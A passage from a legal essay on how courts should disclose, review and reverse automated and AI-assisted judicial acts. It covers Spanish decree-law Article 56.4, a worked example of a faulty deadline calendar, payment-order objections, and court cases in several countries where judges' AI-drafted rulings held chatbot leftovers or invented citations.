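UNESCO's guidelines, which informed Paraguay's rules, contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditability, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). An audit can find faults that no party would notice, but it helps a litigant only if someone acts on the results in time. CEPEJ's guidelines would help the parties more directly by letting them know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce.

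Without a duty to disclose AI use, each judge decides whether to disclose it. In the Texas election-law appeal, the trial judge could have let the Fifth Circuit know whether he had used AI in that case by adding one sentence to his ruling.

There are good arguments against making disclosure compulsory. Losing parties might appeal over any mention of AI, even a spelling check, and the delay would harm the winning party. Judges do not list the search engines they use or the paragraphs an assistant drafted. Some judges might give up a useful tool to avoid suspicion, or use it secretly. If every ruling carried a standard disclosure sentence, readers would soon ignore it.

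Brazil's resolution reflects another concern, that transparency could harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. The point about credibility is weak, because if people would trust a ruling less on learning how a judge produced it, they have an interest in knowing, and they may trust courts even less if they find out from a newspaper. Unnecessary appeals are a more serious problem, but courts can reduce them by making clear that the use of AI is not in itself a ground of appeal.

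A narrow duty would meet most of these objections. Courts would label every automated act, and judges would disclose any use of AI to draft reasons or to assess, translate or summarise evidence. They would not have to mention spelling checks or general research. Disclosures should be specific, because a party could do much more with "a drafting tool produced the first version of the section on interest" than with a statement that the court "may use AI".

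### Too much information

Access can also fail because a party receives too much. A debtor's lawyer who has three hours for a case and receives 6,000 pages of code and server logs may never find the line with the wrong address. Julià-Pijoan warns about this illusion of control, a term he takes from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale. He adds that so much information can make it harder to establish who is responsible. A supplier or ministry with something to hide could therefore benefit from disclosing more.

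His answer is reviewability. For the debtor, this might mean one page showing the address, its source, the time of dispatch and the rule the program applied.

But someone has to choose what goes on that page. If the ministry that designed the program chooses, it may leave out the detail that would expose a fault, and the debtor will not know that anything is missing. The committee that coordinates electronic justice could consult lawyers and then set standard content for each type of act, so that nobody selects the facts case by case. A party who found something suspicious could then ask for the full log, and if the party could not afford an expert to read it, the court could appoint one.

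Some people will still need the technical material. Civio wanted BOSCO's code to check how the program treated applicants in general, which a one-page explanation of a single refusal would not have shown. Courts should therefore publish code and test results for specialists where security allows, but this should not replace the page that a debtor can read.

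## Reversing an automated act and redoing it without automation

When a trace shows that a program miscounted a deadline, the court has to undo the act and deal with its consequences. Under Article 56.4 of the Spanish decree-law, as consolidated in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, court systems must ensure that automated acts can also be performed without automation (point (b)) and that automated acts "already produced" can be disabled, reversed or deprived of effect (point (c)).

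### Disabling, reversing and depriving of effect

The decree-law does not define these three verbs, but their ordinary meanings differ. Disabling an act stops people and programs from relying on it for the time being. A clerk who disables a declaration that a judgment is final would lock it so nobody could start enforcement, but the declaration would stay in the file. Reversing an act returns the file to its earlier state, so the system takes the case out of the archive and shows the time for appeal as still running. Depriving an act of effect means it no longer counts in law, even if the screen still shows it.

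"Disable" is an odd verb for an act that already exists, since people normally disable a function. The drafters may also have wanted courts to be able to switch the automation off, but point (c) covers only past acts. Read literally, it would let a court withdraw wrong declarations already made but give it no means of preventing new ones. Point (b) helps because a court that can do the work by hand can switch the program off and continue the work.

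The article links the three verbs with "or", so a ministry could argue that a system complies if it offers only one of them. That reading would defeat the article's purpose, because restoring the file is enough to correct a page number but does not help a tenant who has already received a mistaken demand and believes it.

Reversing an automated act involves both a change to the data, which someone with the right access can make in seconds, and a legal decision by an authority with power over the act. Either can happen without the other. If a technician reopens a case without such a decision, the judgment creditor loses a declaration in their favour. If a judge annuls a declaration but nobody updates the system, the case still appears as final, and the next program that reads its status will act on it. The safest order is to disable the act at once, take the legal decision, and then restore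 the file to match it.

### Who can order a reversal

Article 56.4 places its duties on the court's systems, so in practice they fall on the ministry or region that supplies the software. The article does not specify who may order a reversal, how to request one or how long it may take, so the ordinary division of powers has to apply. The clerk can withdraw an act within the clerk's powers, and only a judge can set aside a judge's order. The technician who runs the system should only carry out these decisions.

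Whether a party can demand a reversal is less clear. On a narrow reading, point (c) only requires the software to make reversal possible. A broad reading would let anyone affected by an automated act insist that a person redo it. Julià-Pijoan supports part of the broad reading. He argues that human review of automated acts must be available, citing the GDPR, the right to effective judicial protection and Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights. But a person who reviews an act may confirm it rather than redo it.

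The text best supports a middle position. Point (b) makes a non-automated act possible, so it probably doesn't let a party insist beforehand that a clerk number the pages by hand. Once the act exists, a person should examine it if a party gives a plausible reason to doubt it. If the doubt is justified, the court cannot refuse to correct the act on the ground that the software lacks a function for this, because the decree-law required one.

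Point (c) creates no new appeal either, so a party has to use the remedies that already exist in Spanish procedure. Courts can correct obvious slips at any time. A party can ask a clerk to reconsider a procedural decision, normally within five days. A court can annul an act that broke an essential rule of procedure and left someone unable to defend themselves. Five days is a short time to discover that a two-line declaration relied on a faulty holiday calendar, so the period should start only when the party has received the basic trace.

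The decree-law has no rule on what happens to an act that nobody can trace or reverse. For hearings by videoconference, article 61 provides that breaking the rules on identification and signatures does not by itself make the hearing void, and that the administration checks any disputed identification. Articles 56 to 58 have no similar provision. A court would probably apply the general rule and annul an untraceable act only if it harmed the party's defence. The court should not, however, require the party to prove that harm from records that the court failed to keep.

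### A judgment wrongly declared final

In the earlier example of case 412/2026, a faulty holiday calendar led a program to declare a judgment final a day early, on 30 September. A clerk soon noticed, but suppose nobody had. Because the program had closed the case, it would have filed the debtor's appeal as a late document.

The creditor waits the 20 working days that Spanish law gives a debtor to pay a final judgment, then asks for enforcement. On 3 November a judge orders it, relying on the declaration, and two days later a bank freezes €3,400. The court's system also sends an automatic notice to a regional housing office, whose rules exclude people with unpaid judgment debts. On 10 November the office suspends the debtor's €250 monthly rent grant. On 16 November the debtor's lawyer asks what happened to the appeal.

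The clerk learns from the trace that the program used the faulty calendar, that the appeal arrived in time on 1 October, and that the housing office received a notice. A search for the same calendar version finds 37 other judgments that the program declared final a day early. The court should write to the parties in all 37, including the 35 in which nobody tried to appeal on the extra day, because a party who planned to file that morning may have given up after seeing the case marked as final.

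Spanish law makes a false declaration of finality easier to reverse. A judgment becomes final when the time for appeal runs out without an appeal, and the declaration only records this. A false declaration therefore does not make the judgment final or take away the debtor's right to appeal. The clerk still has to remove the declaration, because other people have relied on it.

To redo the act without automation, the clerk would:

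1. disable the declaration, so that no further step can rely on it;
2. ask both parties for comments, since the creditor may dispute the date of service;
3. count the days by hand from the delivery receipt and the official list of local holidays;
4. withdraw the declaration, record why, and send the appeal on;
5. refer the enforcement order to the judge and notify the housing office.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Point (b) requires a non-automated form of the act, and a person running the faulty program does not meet that requirement. A clerk who types the date of service into the court's deadline calculator will get the same wrong answer if the calculator reads the same calendar.

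| Consequence | Who can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment marked as final | Clerk | The original entry, which should stay in the log |
| Enforcement order | Judge | Legal costs, unless someone refunds them |
| €3,400 frozen | Judge, then the bank | Bills that the debtor could not pay |
| Rent grant suspended | Housing office | Weeks without the grant, and perhaps arrears |
| People who learned of the debt | Nobody | Damage to the debtor's reputation |

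The creditor could ask the judge to keep the money frozen, because Spanish law allows provisional enforcement while an appeal is pending. The debtor could then oppose the request, which they had no chance to do the first time. For losses that no decision can reverse, the debtor can claim compensation from the State for the malfunctioning of the justice system. This requires another procedure and will not restore a tenancy that ended over the arrears.

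### When the error reaches another authority

The notice to the housing office is a proactive act. Point (c) mentions only automated acts, whereas point (a) mentions both automated and proactive ones. Point (c) should still cover the notice, since article 56.3 defines proactive acts as a kind of automated act.

The housing office's decision is harder to reverse because the court has no power over it. The clerk can withdraw the notice, but the grant stays suspended until the office lifts the suspension under its own rules. If the office treats reinstatement as a new application, the debtor may have to challenge the suspension separately, within a different time limit and before a different body. By then, the office may also have passed the information to the town council. The false fact survives in each copy, and the court's log records only the first transfer.

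The debtor may also be the last to know, because they see only the consequences of a notice sent between two computers. They might learn that the grant has stopped without learning that a court's calendar was the cause.

The committee that coordinates electronic justice could reduce these problems in advance, because article 56.3 gives it the task of helping to define the parameters and compatibility requirements for proactive acts. It could require every receiving system to accept a cancellation message and to flag any decision that relied on the cancelled notice. The sending system could keep a list of recipients and copy each notice to the person concerned. Delaying notices would also help. If the court's system had waited ten working days after the enforcement order before notifying the housing office, the debtor's lawyer would have raised the problem before the notice went out. Some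 notices cannot wait, such as one that lifts an arrest warrant, so the delay should depend on whether a wrong notice or a late one would do more harm.

The rollback plans that CEPEJ recommends apply to the whole system, returning it to an earlier version of the software or to the previous way of working. In case 412/2026, a rollback would stop the program from using the faulty calendar but leave all 38 early declarations in force. A useful rollback protocol would therefore also cover acts already issued. It would name the person who can halt the program, set the number of errors that triggers a halt, and specify how to find the affected cases and who will redo the acts.

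### Payment orders and the debtor's objection

Payment-order procedures allow a simpler kind of reversal. If the debtor objects, the case moves to an ordinary court without anyone having to find an error in the automated step.

Germany's code of civil procedure expressly allows machine processing of payment orders. The court does not examine whether the creditor is owed the money, and the order has to make that clear to the debtor. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give reasons. If either party then asks for a contested procedure, the case goes to the court that would hear an ordinary claim. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, and the debtor has another two weeks to object to that order.

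The European order for payment, under Regulation 1896/2006, works in a similar way for cross-border claims. Article 8 requires the court to check the application form and whether the claim appears founded, and it allows this check to be automated. The debtor has 30 days to oppose the order, again without giving reasons. If the debtor opposes it, the case continues under ordinary civil procedure, unless the creditor has asked for it to end at that point.

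For someone without a lawyer, an objection of this kind is a much better remedy than an appeal. The debtor does not need the trace, an expert or even a theory of what went wrong, and the creditor has to prove the debt from the beginning. This makes it easier to accept automating the first step, including in Spain, where an objection has the same effect.

The safeguard fails if the order never reaches the debtor. The second chance in Germany gives the court another occasion to reach the debtor, but it helps less if both documents go to the same outdated address. The European regulation also allows a review after the 30 days in exceptional cases, for example when the debtor, through no fault of their own, did not receive the order in time to respond.

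Spain could use the same idea for other automated acts. A program could give notice that it will declare a judgment final in three working days, and refer the question to a clerk if anyone objects. In case 412/2026, the debtor's lawyer would have replied that the appeal was already on file. Creditors would wait three days longer in every case, which seems a minor delay when a declaration can lead to a frozen account, but such notice would be pointless for page numbering.

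### Rulings that judges withdrew

A judge who signs a draft written by AI has issued an ordinary ruling, so article 56.4 does not apply. Courts in several countries have had to decide under their general rules whether to undo such rulings.

Two federal judges in the United States withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025. One of them, Neals (2025), explained in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a New Jersey securities case, against the judge's policy. The court issued an early draft of the ruling by mistake on 30 June, and the judge withdrew it after defence counsel pointed out errors on 22 July. His corrected opinion in late August again declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

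The second ruling, of 20 July, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it and that chambers had released it without the usual review. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections and the plaintiffs did not object. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges maintained that the errors had not affected their overall rulings.

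Both judges also removed the flawed text from the public docket, the official list of documents in a case. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee that oversees the courts, asked them to put the originals back to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate refused because he thought a flawed order on the record would cause confusion and that people without lawyers might cite it. Neals gave the same reason for removing his draft.

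The judges' concern is reasonable, but a court can meet it by marking every page "withdrawn". Removal makes the original text harder to find, a problem the judges do not address in their letters. The Mississippi order was in force for three days, and anyone who wants to know what it required on 21 July needs that text. The clerk's office keeps a copy, and the order is also attached to a later motion, but a reader who finds it there gets less explanation than a marked docket entry would give.

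The date of the replacement is also in dispute. Magnolia Tribune reported that Wingate backdated the amended order as if it were the original. Wingate's letter describes a docket that noted the replacement and a separate entry on 23 July. Both accounts could be accurate if the new text carried the old date while the docket recorded the change. A corrected ruling should carry its own date, and a clerk should not overwrite an automated declaration, because a court can cancel an act's effects without erasing the evidence that it existed.

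### The Chubut conviction

Two courts in the Argentine province of Chubut reached opposite conclusions about the same ruling. In June 2025 a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a burglary in the town of Esquel. The written judgment contained a sentence that a chatbot had evidently addressed to the judge: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

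Point IV rejected the defence's objections to the main evidence, security-camera footage and an expert report based on it. The appeal chamber noticed the leftover sentence on its own initiative and annulled the conviction in October 2025. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel reasoned that nobody could trace how the trial judge had reached his conclusion, because he had not recorded his use of AI or his instructions to it. The leftover sentence also suggested that he had not reviewed the text properly and had probably delegated the decision. The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge and barred the prosecution from using the new trial to show videos it had failed to show at the first.

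On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, overturned the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court may annul a ruling only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Chubut's rules on AI bind judges, but breaking them is not in itself a ground of annulment. An appeal court reviews the reasons in the judgment, and a judge's deliberations are secret, so the judge need not account for the materials used in them. The Tribunal sent the case back without confirming the conviction, and a new panel of the appeal chamber must decide the defence's original grounds of appeal.

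The weak point in the high court's ruling is its finding of no concrete harm. Judge Martín Zacchino of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel had noted that point IV described the video evidence as presented and played, although the prosecution never played it at the trial. This looks like an error a judge would have caught by reviewing the text, and it concerns the evidence the defence was disputing. The high court did not discuss the error, but the new panel still can, because the defence had complained that the trial judge never saw the footage.

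### Whether hidden AI use should void a ruling

The Chubut courts disagreed about whether undisclosed AI use is enough to void a ruling or whether an error must also have affected someone. Other courts have since faced the same question, often in cases with more obvious errors.

The argument for annulment starts from the right to a decision by the competent judge. If a judge handed the decision to a chatbot, the party was denied that right, even if the result is correct. The party also cannot show what difference the AI made if the judge kept no record of it, so requiring proof of harm benefits the judges who record least. *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, a February 2026 article in the Daily Journal, argues that California should reverse any decision that rests on fabricated precedents, because an appeal court cannot review reasoning based on cases that do not exist. The title refers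 to a doctrine that lets appeal courts uphold a correct result reached for the wrong reasons.

The first argument against automatic annulment is that a victim may have to testify again, and a creditor may wait another year, because of something the judge did. Annulment would also be a poor deterrent. Estefanía acknowledged that her chamber would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover sentence. Judges who disclosed their AI use would therefore be at greater risk of annulment than those who deleted such sentences.

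Most of the rulings that courts have annulled had faults beyond hidden AI use. In Cajamarca, Peru, an appeal chamber annulled a January 2026 judgment about title to land after finding another message from an AI assistant to the judge. According to Infobae's *Juez usó IA para redactar una sentencia y no borró el texto* (2026), the chamber stressed that judges may use AI, but objected that this judge had hidden his use and accepted the proposal without checking the reasoning or comparing it with the evidence. Crónica Viva's *Sala Superior anula condena porque juez de primera instancia usó IA* (2026) reports that a criminal appeal court in Lima Norte annulled a 14-year sentence that cited up to seven nonexistent or irrelevant precedents.

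Courts have also looked at how much the false material mattered. An appeal chamber in Azul, Argentina, annulled a December 2025 ruling because invented citations were essential to it. The ruling had denied an official his fees. En Línea Noticias' *Alucinaciones de la IA* reports that the judges asked a library to find the sources and then telephoned the lower court, which blamed a "web error". In June 2026 a Georgia appeal court set aside part of an order in a discrimination case. The claimants' lawyer had drafted the order, which cited at least one invented case, and the trial judge had signed it. But CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* mentions other legal errors in the order, so the invented case may not have been decisive.

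A California appeal court upheld a ruling on who would keep a couple's dog, even though the ruling relied on fictitious cases. The court thought the judge could have reached the same result without the false citations, according to La Nación's *Un abogado usó la IA en un juicio y presentó casos ficticios*. It also held that the man had lost the right to complain because he had not objected at trial. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains that his own lawyer had drafted the order containing the citations. That makes the result easier to defend. It would be much harsher on a party who had no chance to see the order before the judge signed it.

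An automated act may need to be reversed even if its outcome was correct. In Colombia, a defence lawyer found a draft conviction with an 18-year sentence in the digital file before closing arguments. The judge had used AI to assess the victim's credibility. Blu Radio's *Corte apartó a jueza que habría redactado condena con IA* reports that the Supreme Court removed her and gave the case to another court. The conviction might have been correct on the evidence, but the defendant was entitled to a judge who had not yet decided, and reviewing the reasons later could not have provided one.

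The better rule lies between the two positions. A judge's undisclosed use of automation should lead to discipline if it breaks a rule, but should not by itself be grounds for annulling the ruling. The appeal court should annul the ruling if specific evidence, such as a chatbot's message, an invented precedent or a false statement about the file, indicates that the judge did not examine a disputed point. The ruling should stand if the remaining reasons, or a sealed record of the draft, show that the judge did examine it. A judge who has lost impartiality should leave the case whatever the likely outcome.

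Under this rule, the Esquel chamber had good grounds to question point IV, but perhaps not to order a whole new trial. Another judge could have ruled again on the disputed evidence and decided whether the conviction could stand without it, if the law allowed a judge who had not heard the witnesses to do so. In Cajamarca, the chamber ordered only a new judgment. A limited remedy burdens the parties less, and courts may be more willing to grant it.

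Spanish courts have no specific rule to apply. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of legal commentators, addresses the lack of a clear procedural framework for AI. Under the general Spanish rule, courts consider whether a breach left someone unable to defend themselves, which is closer to the Chubut high court's approach than to the appeal chamber's.

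### Whether anyone can still do the work

All these remedies depend on a person who can redo the act. A court could formally comply with point (b) by keeping a "manual" button, but the right to a non-automated act would have no practical effect if nobody had used the button for five years and the clerks who knew the procedure had retired.

The work of redoing automated acts by hand is easy to underestimate. Suppose a court declares 12,000 judgments final each year, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. That is 2,000 hours, more than one full-time post. If the court cuts the post after automating the task and the program then fails for ten working days, about 500 declarations will pile up, and the remaining staff will need more than 80 hours to clear them. A faulty calendar adds to the work because the court also has to recheck old cases while new ones arrive.

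Keeping enough staff to replace the program completely would cancel most of the savings. A cheaper option is to have clerks process a small random sample by hand all year round. At 2%, that would be 240 declarations and 40 hours a year. The clerks would keep the skill, and the court could compare their answers with the program's, which might reveal a missing holiday before any account is frozen. The clerks have to use independent sources, or they will only confirm the program's mistakes.

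For a longer failure, the court needs a plan for which acts to do first. Declarations that lead to enforcement or release from custody should come before copies and page numbers. Neighbouring courts could lend clerks, but this would not help if the same program had failed in all of them. The decree-law already has a fallback for service of documents. If electronic service is impossible, the court must use the other methods in procedural law and add proof of service to the electronic file. This works because those methods are still in regular use. For acts that only a program now performs, the ministry should have to show, before it removes the last clerk's post, that a clerk can still complete the act from the file alone.
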